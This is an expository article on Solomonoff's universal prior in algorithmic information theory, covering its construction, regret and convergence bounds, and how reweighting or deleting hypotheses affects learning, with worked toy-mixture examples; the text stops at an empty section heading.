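# Solomonoff's universal prior, and what deleting or reweighting its hypotheses does to learning

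## How the universal prior is built and why it learns

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American researcher, proposed it in the 1960s. It belongs to epistemology, as one answer to how evidence supports a forecast, and to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies the lengths of computer programs. The method starts from a universal prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible data by combining every rule that a computer program can express, each with a positive starting weight. As data arrive, the rules that predicted them well gain weight and the others lose it.

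Later writers have suggested editing this prior by deleting some of its rules, changing their weights, or keeping only a smaller family of rules. Some want a method that a real computer can run. Others want to change the behaviour of an agent that relies on the prior, such as Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. How much an edit affects learning depends on what makes the original prior learn, which is a single inequality. The inequality can be proved in one line, but the construction that precedes it takes more work.

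### Sequence prediction and the choice of a prior

The data are a string of bits, 0s and 1s, that grows one bit at a time. At each step, a predictor sees the string so far, x, and gives a probability for the next bit. Using bits is less restrictive than it seems, because classification and curve-fitting can be recast as continuing a sequence, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*.

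A hypothesis is a rule, given by a program, that assigns to each finite string x a probability μ(x) that the data begin with x. The probability it gives to a 1 after x is μ(x1)/μ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Each hypothesis has a weight. After each bit, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the bit, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If one hypothesis gave the bit probability 0.9 and another gave it 0.5, the ratio of the first weight to the second grows by a factor of 1.8. A hypothesis that gave the bit probability zero has zero weight from then on.

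Bayes' rule does not supply the starting weights, and these can matter a great deal. Suppose there are a million ravens, and someone starts with uniform weights over the proportion that is black. Rathmanner and Hutter calculate that after seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, this person should assign a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, to all ravens being black. The arithmetic is correct, but hardly any scientist reasons like that. The problem is the prior, which gave almost no probability to the general law that all ravens are black.

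*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes what it calls the Bayesian establishment view, on which the question of which prior is right has no answer. On this view, a prior expresses the assumptions someone brings to the data, and no prior is universal because those assumptions suit some circumstances and fail in others. Machine learning has a parallel doctrine, called "no free lunch", which holds that a learning method that succeeds on some kinds of data must fail on others.

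*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) set out several models of induction, one of them equivalent to a Bayesian predictor. In that model, the starting probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.) The paper offered few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, gave the idea a rigorous basis in a dissertation of January 1971, available in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010). In *A General System for Machine Learning*, his introduction to the 1964 paper, Vitányi describes the achievement as a single "universal" distribution that can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. He adds that nobody can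 compute that distribution.

### Programs from coin flips

The construction begins with a monotone machine, which is a Turing machine that reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, and has a separate work tape. It cannot change a bit it has written, so its output can only grow, as a sequence of data does.

Some monotone machines are universal. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) adopts a definition in which every monotone machine has a code word, and no code word is the beginning of another. A universal machine U reads a code word, then behaves exactly as the machine that word names would on the rest of the tape.

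Now fill U's input tape with the results of fair coin flips. A particular program p, of length ℓ(p) bits, appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). A three-bit program turns up one time in eight and a twenty-bit program about once in a million. The universal prior gives to a string x the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p that make U print x first.

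"Minimal" means that p would no longer print x if its last bit were removed. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program repeatedly, with different useless bits added to the end.

The formula gives short programs more weight, but Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same sum without assuming this preference. They give equal probability to all programs of exactly ℓ bits, for some large ℓ. A five-bit program can be padded to ℓ bits in 2^(ℓ−5) ways, and every padded version prints the same thing. Together, these versions make up 2^(−5), or one thirty-second, of the total. Shorter programs get more weight because they can be padded in more ways, and every ten extra bits of length divide a program's weight by 1,024.

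A short program can print a million zeros, so M gives that string a fairly large probability. For a million bits without any pattern, the shortest program is more or less the string itself plus an instruction to copy it out, and it contributes around 2^(−1,000,000).

The prior also includes chance processes, although the machine itself is deterministic. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) distinguishes two sorts of program on the tape. Deterministic programs print one fixed output. Samplers keep reading the tape after their code ends and use the later coin flips as a source of randomness. Levin proved that samplers cover every computable probability distribution over infinite sequences. A sampler can treat the coin flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. To imitate a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7, it cuts the interval at 0.7 and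 prints a 1 if the number falls below the cut and a 0 if it falls above. For the next bit, it cuts the piece containing the number in the same proportions.

One awkward feature remains. Some programs print x and then stop, and others print x and run on for ever without printing anything more. Such a program contributes to M(x) but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so

M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x).

For a true probability measure, the two sides would be equal. An assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. The shortfall occurs after every string, and Wood and colleagues show that after a string x of n bits, the missing share of the probability is at least c·2^(−K(n)). Here c is a positive constant and K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n, the length of the shortest program that prints n. The proof takes any program that prints x and puts in front of it an instruction to halt after n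 bits. This instruction adds about K(n) bits, and the new program prints x and then stops.

The prior includes stalling programs because no program can list exactly the machines that never stall, whereas listing all machines is easy. One reason Levin gives for moving to the wider class is that no computable measure dominates every computable measure, a result close to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Some have tried to interpret the missing probability, for instance as the chance that the world ends and the data with it. Sterkenburg is unconvinced, since the bits themselves could encode such an ending, and he treats the semimeasure as mainly a formal device, which seems the safer reading.

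### The same prior as a weighted mixture

Every program for U consists of a code word followed by whatever the named machine reads. Wood and colleagues use this to sort the sum M(x) by code word. All the programs that begin with the code word of machine i share the factor 2^(−length of that code word). What remains, once one takes out this factor, is the probability that machine i prints x first when it runs on coin flips. Call that P_i(x). Then

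M(x) = the sum over all machines i of 2^(−length of code word i) × P_i(x).

The sum over programs is now a weighted average of hypotheses. No code word is a prefix of another, so the weights add up to at most one.

Which hypotheses are in it? Each P_i is a semimeasure, and it is lower semicomputable: a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that only ever rise, but without knowing how close they are. The converse holds as well, apart from a technicality about the empty string. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure is the P_i of some monotone machine. So one can skip the coin flips and write the prior directly as a mixture,

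ξ(x) = the sum over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν of w(ν) × ν(x),

with every weight w(ν) above zero, a total weight of at most one, and weights that are themselves lower semicomputable. Wood and colleagues proved that the two recipes yield exactly the same set of priors. The computable probability measures, which include more or less every model that scientists write down, are all in the mixture.

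A common choice of weight is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Rathmanner and Hutter think this choice reconciles two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, because no weight is zero, and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest, because the weight halves with each additional bit of program length.

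### Dominance and the regret bound

Pick any hypothesis μ in the mixture. Every term of the sum is zero or positive, so the whole is at least as large as the one term that belongs to μ:

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x), for every string x.

ξ dominates μ if, for every string x, ξ(x) is at least a fixed positive fraction of μ(x). The fraction may be tiny, but it is the same for strings of any length.

To see what this gives a predictor, one needs a score. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, in bits. A bit that had probability 1/2 costs 1 bit of loss, and one that had probability 1/8 costs 3. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so the losses add up, and a measure μ has total loss −log μ(x) on the data x. The regret of one predictor against another is the difference between their totals. Dominance limits the mixture's regret against μ at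 once:

−log ξ(x) − (−log μ(x)) = log( μ(x)/ξ(x) ) ≤ −log w(μ).

If μ starts with weight 2^(−100), the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than μ over the whole data sequence, however long it is. This bound holds wherever the data come from. So if some hypothesis in the mixture does well on the data, the mixture does nearly as well, even if none of its hypotheses is true.

The guarantee is also useful when no hypothesis in the mixture matches the source exactly. For example, no hypothesis states the exact bias of a coin if that bias is a number no program can compute. But a Bayesian who spreads belief smoothly over all possible biases assigns probabilities by a computable procedure, so that procedure is itself in the mixture. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the universal prior falls behind such a learner by no more than a constant. In September 2026, Troiani and Murfet extended this result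 to a broad class of statistical models with continuous parameters. For each model, they built one fixed machine that picks a region of parameter values at random and narrows it as the data grow. The probability this machine gives any string is within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of the probability from the full Bayesian calculation. Dominance applies to the machine because it has a code word.

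Sterkenburg argues that the proof of the universal prior's success uses only dominance, not the preference for simplicity that admirers often credit. One can even generate the same priors from random input that does not come from a fair coin, and then short programs no longer correspond neatly to high probability. This is persuasive about why the guarantee exists, but simplicity still affects the size of the bound, −log w(μ), which shrinks as the weight of μ grows. Under the weights 2^(−K(μ)), the bound for a hypothesis is the length of its shortest program. The mixture can learn all its hypotheses because their weights are positive, and the preference for simplicity gives simpler ones smaller bounds.

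### Convergence to a computable source

Suppose the data come from a computable source μ, such as a coin with a computable bias or a program that prints the digits of π. No predictor has a smaller expected log loss under μ than μ itself, so the mixture's expected regret at each step is zero or more, and it is larger the further the mixture's forecast is from μ's. But the total expected regret can never exceed −log w(μ). An infinite series of nonnegative terms can have a finite total only if the terms shrink to zero, so the gap between the two forecasts must shrink to zero too. With probability 1 under μ, the universal prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

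In 1978 Solomonoff proved a version of this that includes a rate. In the form given in Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003), the expected sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and the true probability, over the whole endless sequence, is at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, this bound is about 35 for a source μ that takes K(μ) = 100 bits to describe, so the expected number of steps at which the forecast misses the true probability by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

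The bound does not fix when those misses occur. A source can behave simply for a long time and then turn complicated, in which case the errors come late. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on the errors still to come, which depends on how much information one would have to add to the data already seen in order to describe the source. Their example is a picture that takes a million bits to describe, shown over and over. At first the bound on the total error is about a million. After one showing, the bound on the remaining error is small, because the only thing left to learn is that the picture repeats.

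Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptional sequences, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. Convergence can also leave large relative errors in the probabilities of rare events. Hutter describes a source that gives a 1 at step t with probability ½·t^(−3), in a mixture with one rival that gives it ½·t^(−2). If the data are all zeros, as they may well be, the difference between the mixture's probability of a 1 and the true probability goes to zero, but the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit. This is harmless for forecasting the next bit, but it matters to anyone who stakes a great deal on a rare event.

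Another assumption is that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this very weak, arguing that every known physical system obeys rules that a machine can follow, given a supply of random bits. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption and is hard to evaluate. The regret bound does not need it, so that bound is the more robust of the two results.

### Why a program can only approximate the prior

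In principle, a simple procedure can estimate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each a little more time on every round, and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a minimal program p prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but we never know how much is missing, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x on the next one.

Predictions are harder to compute than the prior itself. The probability of a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both numbers rise as the computation runs, so the estimate of their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions are only computable in the limit, which means the estimates converge to the right value, but the next estimate may be worse than the last. Rescaling M into a true probability measure does not help. Hutter notes that the new measure can keep dominance,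 but it no longer has approximations that rise steadily from below.

In a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff maintained that the universal prior's incomputability "in no way inhibits" practical prediction. The usual plan is to cap the running time of the programs and raise the cap as resources allow. Sterkenburg objects that any such capped version is a computable predictor and so loses the one property that set the universal prior apart, convergence on every computable source. Worse, one can choose the universal machine and the cap so that any computable method counts as an "approximation". Solomonoff's claim can still be true if it means only that some capped versions predict well on real data, but the theorems about M do not explain why those versions do so.

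### A mixture small enough to work by hand

Four hypotheses are enough to show how the prior works. Z predicts zeros forever. A predicts alternating bits (0101…). F treats every bit as a fair coin flip. S predicts ten zeros and then ones forever. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 respectively, which leaves 1/16 unassigned.

Coin flips would produce these weights on a toy machine with the code words 0 for Z, 10 for A, 110 for F and 1110 for S. After reading 110, the machine copies the rest of its input to its output. On 1111 it stalls without printing anything, which accounts for the unassigned weight. The machine is not universal, since it can only do four things.

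Let the data begin with ten zeros. A drops out at the second bit. Z and S have predicted every bit with certainty, and F has given the string a probability of 2^(−10). So

ξ(ten zeros) = 1/2 + 1/16 + (1/8)·2^(−10) ≈ 0.5626.

For a 1 to follow, either S or F must supply it:

ξ(ten zeros, then a 1) = 1/16 + (1/8)·2^(−11) ≈ 0.0626.

The chance of a 1 after ten zeros is the second number divided by the first, about 0.111, and nearly all of it comes from S.

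| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Weight after ten zeros | Weight if a 1 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z: all zeros | 0.5 | 0.8887 | 0 |
| A: 0101… | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| F: fair coin | 0.125 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| S: ten zeros, then ones | 0.0625 | 0.1111 | 0.999 |

If the 1 comes, the mixture's log loss on that bit is about 3.2 bits. This rules out Z, which held almost nine tenths of the weight, and S takes nearly all of it. The probability that the next bit is also a 1 is then 0.9995. S can take over, despite never having the most weight during the first ten bits, because its weight stayed above zero.

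The regret bound for S is −log(1/16), or 4 bits. S predicts its own sequence perfectly, so the mixture's regret equals its total loss. The mixture loses 0.74 bits over the ten zeros (mostly on the second, when A was still plausible), 3.17 on the surprise, and less than 0.002 on all the ones that follow, however many there are. The total is 3.91 bits, slightly below 4 because the first forecast excludes the unassigned sixteenth of the prior.

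If an eleventh zero comes instead, S is finished and Z holds more than 99.9% of the weight.

In the toy mixture, the chance of a 1 is only about 0.0002 after nine zeros, rises to 0.111 after ten, and falls to 0.00006 after eleven. The universal prior has similar jumps because it contains a hypothesis like S, "n zeros and then ones", for every number n, with a weight of roughly 2^(−K(n)). Rathmanner and Hutter report that the probability of a break after n identical bits is also 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, so it is higher when n has a short description. A break after 1,000,000 identical bits is more probable than one after 982,093, though both are very improbable, and the probabilities over all n have a finite sum.

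Most numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits, and for these 2^(−K(n)) is about 1/n, up to a factor that grows slowly with n. In 1971 Levin gave this 1/n estimate for the typical universal probability of a 1 after n zeros. A footnote in the English text applies it to the sunrise. After ten thousand years of sunrises, someone who knew nothing else about the Sun would put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at about 1 in 3,650,000.

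## Changing the weights while keeping every hypothesis

Reweighting is the mildest edit to a universal prior because it changes the hypotheses' weights but keeps them all above zero. If the new weights are lower semicomputable, the result is another universal prior, which dominates everything the old one did, though with different constants. Reweighting is equivalent to changing the universal machine, so choosing a machine also chooses the weights.

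### From weights to a machine and back

A machine determines a hypothesis's weight by the length of the hypothesis's code word, with longer code words giving smaller weights. It is harder to start with a list of lower semicomputable weights and find a universal machine that reproduces them when it runs on coin flips.

Wood and colleagues construct a machine that selects hypotheses with the given weights by splitting each weight into powers of two. A weight of 5/8 is 1/2 + 1/8, so its hypothesis gets one code word of one bit and another of three bits. If a program can only approximate the weight from below, the construction adds the pieces one by one as the approximation rises. No code word may be the beginning of another, and the Kraft–Chaitin theorem guarantees enough such code words if the weights add up to at most one. The new machine reads a code word from its tape, finds the hypothesis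 it stands for, and runs a machine for that hypothesis on the rest of the tape. When coin flips determine the tape's bits, the machine selects each hypothesis with a probability equal to its weight.

This proof had a small gap. Many different machines generate the same hypothesis, so a construction that uses one machine per hypothesis may leave some machines out, and the result might not be universal. Sterkenburg (2015) noticed and fixed this in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*. Running any universal machine V on coin flips generates one of the hypotheses on the list, so V can be the machine chosen for that hypothesis. The new machine can then run V, and through V it can run every other machine.

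Sterkenburg also showed that one can always choose computable weights that add up to exactly one. Any leftover weight goes to an empty hypothesis, which assigns probability zero to everything. His proofs rely on the fact that a universal prior does not have a unique set of weights. Every universal prior is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears on its own list of hypotheses, along with all the other universal priors. One can redistribute the weight of such an entry among the hypotheses that make it up without changing the probability of any string.

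Not everything that dominates all the hypotheses is a universal prior, as a counterexample from Wood and colleagues shows. Take any lower semicomputable δ that dominates every hypothesis. Define δ′ by giving the empty string probability 1, setting δ′(0) = δ′(1) = 1/2, and halving δ's probability for every string of two or more bits. Since δ′(x) is never less than half of δ(x), δ′ still dominates every hypothesis, and its total log loss is at most one bit more than δ's. But δ′(0) + δ′(1) = 1, so no probability is missing at the first step. A universal prior always has some missing there, because some of its programs never print anything. So δ′ is not a universal prior, and no reweighting of one can produce it.

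Wood and colleagues ask whether the extra properties of universal priors benefit induction, and they leave the question open. The convergence proof uses only dominance, which δ′ also has.

### Mixing in a favourite

How lopsided can a universal prior be? Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a lemma that answers this. Let ξ be a universal prior and ρ any lower semicomputable hypothesis. Choose rational numbers q and q′, with q above zero, q′ not below zero, and q + q′ no more than one. Then

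ξ′(x) = q·ξ(x) + q′·ρ(x)

is also a universal prior. The proof takes one line. Multiply every old weight by q, then add q′ to the weight of ρ, and all the weights are still positive and lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter state the lemma for environments that respond to an agent's actions, but the same line proves it for sequences.

Suppose ρ assigns probability 1 to the binary digits of π, and let q′ = 7/8 and q = 1/8. The matching machine first reads up to three bits. If it reads 1, 01 or 001, it prints the digits of π. If it reads 000, it passes the rest of the tape to an ordinary universal machine. It can therefore run every program, so it is universal. Anyone who predicts with it starts out at least 87.5% confident that the data are the digits of π. If the data turn out to be something else, the extra log loss is at most 3 bits, because every other hypothesis has kept an eighth of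 its weight. With q = 1/1,024, the limit would be 10 bits.

This kind of prejudice therefore does a predictor little harm. It can harm an agent much more, because Leike and Hutter use the lemma to build a "dogmatic prior" that can keep AIXI following almost any fixed policy.

### What it costs to cut a weight

Now consider the opposite edit. The weights add up to one, and someone divides the weight of a hypothesis μ by k, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again. Before the rescaling, every weight is at least 1/k of its old value, so the edited mixture gives each string at least 1/k of its old probability. The rescaling multiplies everything by

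1 / (1 − w(μ)·(1 − 1/k)),

which is greater than one and so can only help. Taking logarithms, the edited mixture's total log loss exceeds the original's by at most log₂ k bits. This holds for any data of any length, whether or not μ is true. Cutting the true hypothesis by a factor of a thousand costs about 10 bits in total, and cutting it by a factor of a million costs about 20.

The edit can save at most −log₂(1 − w(μ)) bits, which is tiny unless μ started with a large share of the weight.

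The toy mixture from the previous section shows both effects. Recall that S predicts ten zeros and then ones forever. Cut its weight by 2^10, from 1/16 to 2^(−14), and leave Z (all zeros), A (alternating bits) and F (a fair coin) as they were. The forecasts do the rescaling automatically, since each of them is a ratio. After ten zeros,

ξ(ten zeros) = 1/2 + (1/8)·2^(−10) + 2^(−14) ≈ 0.5002

ξ(ten zeros, then a 1) = (1/8)·2^(−11) + 2^(−14) = 2^(−13) ≈ 0.00012.

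The probability of a 1 has fallen from 0.111 to about 0.00024. If a 1 comes, the log loss is 12.0 bits instead of 3.2.

| Ones seen after the ten zeros | Chance that the next bit is 1, original weights | Chance that the next bit is 1, S cut by 2^10 | Weight of S after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.00024 | 0.00012 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9998 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
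| 5 | above 0.9999 | 0.971 | 0.941 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The first 1 eliminates Z, as before, but S no longer takes over at once. After ten zeros and a 1, the weakened S and the fair coin F contribute equally to the sum above, so each has half the weight. Every further 1 doubles the weight of S relative to F, and all the remaining ones together add one more bit to the total loss.

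Over the whole sequence, the edited mixture loses 13.81 bits and the original loses 3.91. The difference is 9.90 bits, just under the limit of log₂ 2^10 = 10 bits. If the data had been all zeros, cutting the weight would have reduced the loss by about 0.1 bits.

Log loss penalizes surprise heavily, but the edit may barely affect other scores. If the predictor only has to name the likelier bit each time, both versions of the toy mixture make exactly one mistake on S's sequence, when the first 1 arrives. Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, derives a general limit on mistakes for a source that prints one fixed sequence. Each mistake means that the bit that came had a probability of at most 1/2, so it added at least one bit of log loss. The number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed −log₂ w(μ). The cut raises this limit from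 4 to 14, even though the actual count stays at one.

The bound on mistakes is weaker when the source is noisy. Even a predictor that knows the source will make mistakes, on average E of them. Hutter proves that the mixture makes at most 2D + 2√(E·D) more, where D is the natural logarithm of 1/w(μ). With E = 10,000 and a starting weight of 1/16, the limit on the extra mistakes is about 340. Dividing the weight by 2^10 raises the limit to about 640. Unlike the extra log loss, the extra mistakes need not stay below a constant as E grows, but they still shrink to zero as a fraction of E.

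### Where two universal priors can disagree

Any two universal priors dominate each other, since each is one of the hypotheses in the other. Their total log losses on the same data therefore differ by at most a constant, which depends on how many bits it takes to simulate one machine on the other. This property, called invariance, is the usual answer to the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary.

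The word "constant" can mislead, because the constant depends on which two machines are being compared. Once they are fixed, one constant bounds the ratio between their priors on every string. But for any given string, one can choose machines whose priors differ on it by as large a factor as one likes. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between two universal priors on a given string "can be literally anything". For example, an ordinary universal prior gives a string of a million random bits a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000). Mixing in, at weight 1/2, a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to exactly those bits followed by zeros raises the string's probability above 1/2, and the resulting prior is still universal.

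A bound can also hold but be too loose to be useful. If the true hypothesis's weight is cut by a factor of 2^1,000,000, the theorem still holds, but its limit is more than a million bits. A predictor that treats every bit as a coin flip takes a million steps to lose that much. Leike and Hutter make a similar point about mistakes on a fixed sequence. If the sequence's shortest program is longer than m bits, the predictor is not guaranteed to make fewer than m mistakes.

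As the data grow, the average log loss per bit of two fixed universal priors converges to the same value, because their total losses differ by at most a constant, and that constant divided by the length of the data shrinks to zero. If the data come from a computable source, both priors' forecasts also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. In 2016 Sterkenburg made the stronger claim that any two universal priors are "asymptotically equivalent", but he withdrew it in his 2018 thesis, giving an easy counterexample. If one prior puts 0.9 of its weight on one computable sequence and another puts 0.9 on a different one, the probabilities they give to the opening stretch of either sequence stay far apart, however long that stretch gets.

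The thesis proves that for every universal machine there are a second machine and an infinite sequence on which the two machines' forecasts for the next bit never converge to each other. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter states this for every pair of universal priors, which is too strong. Halving all the weights of a universal prior gives a different universal prior, by the mixing lemma with q′ = 0, but the forecasts are identical because the factor of one half cancels from every ratio.

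Two priors can give different forecasts forever even though their total losses stay within a constant of each other. The constant limits only the running difference between the totals. One prior can do slightly better on some bits and slightly worse on others, so that the gains and losses offset each other and the difference stays within the limit.

Convergence in the limit is also less reassuring in practice, because computable approximations lose it. Two of them may go on disagreeing even on data from a computable source. Neth (2023) argues from this, as Sterkenburg's chapter reports, that a defender of Solomonoff's method cannot both answer the charge of incomputability by pointing to approximations and answer the charge of arbitrariness by pointing to convergence.

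### Does the preference for short programs do any work?

Proponents of the universal prior sometimes present it as a proof of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs their argument. Solomonoff's predictors assign higher probability to simple continuations of the data, meaning those with short programs. They also converge on the truth whenever the source is computable. Its proponents conclude that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

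Sterkenburg's objection uses the theorem of Wood and colleagues, which shows that predictors that prefer short programs are exactly the mixtures over all lower semicomputable hypotheses. With that description substituted, the argument shows only that predictors that assume a lower semicomputable source do well if the source is lower semicomputable. The same proof works for any countable collection of probability measures, however bizarre. A mixture of them converges on whichever one is true, as long as that one started with positive weight.

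The coin that supplies the machine's input doesn't have to be fair either. Suppose it lands 1 nine times in ten. The one-bit code word 0 has a probability of 0.1, and the seven-bit code word 1111111 has a probability of about 0.48, so the longer code word gets more weight. Yet for every universal machine that runs on the biased coin, another universal machine produces the same prior from a fair one. Sterkenburg's 2015 paper proves this for any computable source of input bits that gives every code word a positive probability and every single infinite sequence a probability of zero.

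The best reply is that no weights with short programs give substantially better bounds than the simplicity weights 2^(−K(ν)). In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter compares the simplicity weights with any other lower semicomputable weights v(ν). The simplicity weights are at least as large for every hypothesis, up to a constant factor that depends on the length of the program for v. If that program is 200 bits long, switching from v to simplicity weights worsens the regret bound by roughly 200 bits at most, whichever hypothesis is true. This also limits how far a universal prior can favour complicated hypotheses. If v gives a large weight to a hypothesis with no short program, the program for v has to contain a description of that hypothesis.

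Sterkenburg considers this optimality "meaningless", because every universal prior can be written with weights that have it. The list of hypotheses includes the simplicity-weighted mixture itself, with some positive weight W. Dividing W among the mixture's members gives each hypothesis ν a weight of at least W·2^(−K(ν)). The argument is correct, so Hutter's result cannot single out one prior as the best. But W might be 2^(−1,000,000), and then the new weights would not usefully improve any bound. Hutter's defence therefore holds only where the constants are small, a limit he acknowledges by restricting it to "reasonable" priors and machines.

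Leike and Hutter call the choice of a reasonable machine a big open question with no answer in sight. The most ambitious attempt to answer it is Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), which tries to average over all machines. Müller hoped that contrived machines would get little weight because other machines rarely imitate them. The approach can be pictured as a random walk that moves from each machine to the machines it imitates. The share of time the walk spent at each machine in the long run would have given a ranking that depended on no particular machine. But Müller found that the walk has no such long-run distribution, and concluded that neither this approach nor any similar one can completely remove the dependence on the choice of machine.

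Any prior that gives positive weight to infinitely many hypotheses must favor some over others, because equal weights would add up to infinity. For the same reason, only finitely many hypotheses can have as much weight as any given one, so the weights must shrink toward zero down the ranking. But any finite set of hypotheses can still be ranked in any order, and people have only ever written down finitely many. So the theorems do not show that short programs deserve more weight. Someone who believes they do needs a further reason, such as a view about what the world is like.

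For a long time Solomonoff regarded the prior's dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw, and he looked for an objective choice. By 2009, according to Sterkenburg's thesis, he had accepted the choice as a necessary and subjective part of the method, a way to build in what one already knows. If he was right, the original weights were somebody's choice too, and reweighting them replaces one set of assumptions with another.

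## Deleting hypotheses and when the deletion has an effect

Dividing a hypothesis's weight by k adds at most log₂ k bits to the learner's total log loss. This bound grows without limit as k increases, so it gives no guarantee for a weight of zero. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a weight of zero stays at zero. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, treats a claim with prior probability zero as refuted from the start, since no evidence can raise its probability.

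Deleting a hypothesis from a universal prior often has the same effect as reweighting it, because the mixture contains the predictions of any one hypothesis many times over. Someone might delete one program for a distribution μ, every program for μ, or every hypothesis from which the mixture could still learn to predict as μ does. The prior can still learn μ after either of the first two deletions, and the third is surprisingly hard to carry out.

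### One program, or one distribution

A universal machine can run every other universal machine, and each of those has its own code word for μ. So μ has infinitely many code words on any universal machine, as Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose the shortest has 100 bits and the next shortest has 112. Blocking the shortest lowers the total weight of μ from about 2^(−100) to no less than 2^(−112). This reweights μ by a factor of at most about 4,000, which raises the bound on total prediction error by at most about 12 bits.

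Blocking all the code words for μ removes μ from the list of hypotheses, but the list still contains ½μ + ½λ, where under λ every bit is a fair coin flip. This hypothesis gives every string at least half the probability that μ gives it. If its weight is 2^(−110), the edited mixture's regret against μ is at most 111 bits. Any other computable hypothesis could replace λ, and any computable fraction above zero could replace ½, so infinitely many hypotheses on the list dominate μ.

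The list also contains every universal prior. Let ξ₂ be one of them, with weight W in the edited mixture, and let w₂(μ) be the weight that ξ₂ gives to μ. Then, for every string x,

edited mixture(x) ≥ W × ξ₂(x) ≥ W × w₂(μ) × μ(x).

The edited mixture dominates μ even though the entry for μ has zero weight. The weight of that entry stays at zero, but if the data come from μ, weight moves to hypotheses that include μ as a component, and their forecasts converge to those of μ.

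Multiplying out the term W × ξ₂ puts μ back on the list with a weight of at least W × w₂(μ), without changing any forecast. Deleting one distribution from a universal prior is therefore a reweighting, though possibly a severe one. If μ had weight 1/2 before the deletion and has an effective weight of 2^(−40) afterwards, learning μ can take about 39 more bits than before.

### Deletion in the toy mixture

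The toy mixture contains no such duplicates. Its hypotheses are Z (all zeros), A (alternating bits), F (a fair coin) and S (ten zeros, then ones for ever), with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Delete S and let the data follow S's sequence. After ten zeros, only F allows a 1:

ξ(ten zeros) = 1/2 + (1/8)·2^(−10) ≈ 0.5001

ξ(ten zeros, then a 1) = (1/8)·2^(−11) = 2^(−14) ≈ 0.00006.

The probability of a 1 is about 0.00012, so the log loss when one appears is 13.0 bits. From then on F has all the weight. It gives every further 1 a probability of 1/2, so each one adds another bit of loss. With S deleted, the total loss reaches 13.81 bits at the first 1 and keeps growing, whereas it stopped at 13.81 bits when the weight of S was only cut by a factor of 1,024.

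Next, add a fifth hypothesis, C = ½S + ½F, with weight 1/64, and again delete only S. Now

ξ(ten zeros) = 1/2 + (1/8)·2^(−10) + (1/64)·(½ + ½·2^(−10)) ≈ 0.5079

ξ(ten zeros, then a 1) = (1/8)·2^(−11) + (1/64)·(½ + ½·2^(−11)) ≈ 0.0079.

The first 1 has a probability of about 0.0155, which gives a log loss of 6.0 bits. C then holds 99.2% of the weight and forecasts almost exactly as S would. The later 1s together add about 0.01 bits of loss.

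| Data so far | Total log loss, original mixture | Total log loss, S deleted | Total log loss, C added and S deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten zeros | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ten zeros, then one 1 | 3.91 | 13.81 | 6.82 |
| Ten zeros, then 10 ones | 3.91 | 22.81 | 6.83 |
| Ten zeros, then 100 ones | 3.91 | 112.81 | 6.83 |
| Ten zeros, then 1,000 ones | 3.91 | 1,012.81 | 6.83 |

Half of C's weight goes to S, so S has an effective weight of 1/128 after the deletion. The regret bound for that weight is 7 bits, and the actual total regret is 6.83 bits.

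### Deleting everything that dominates

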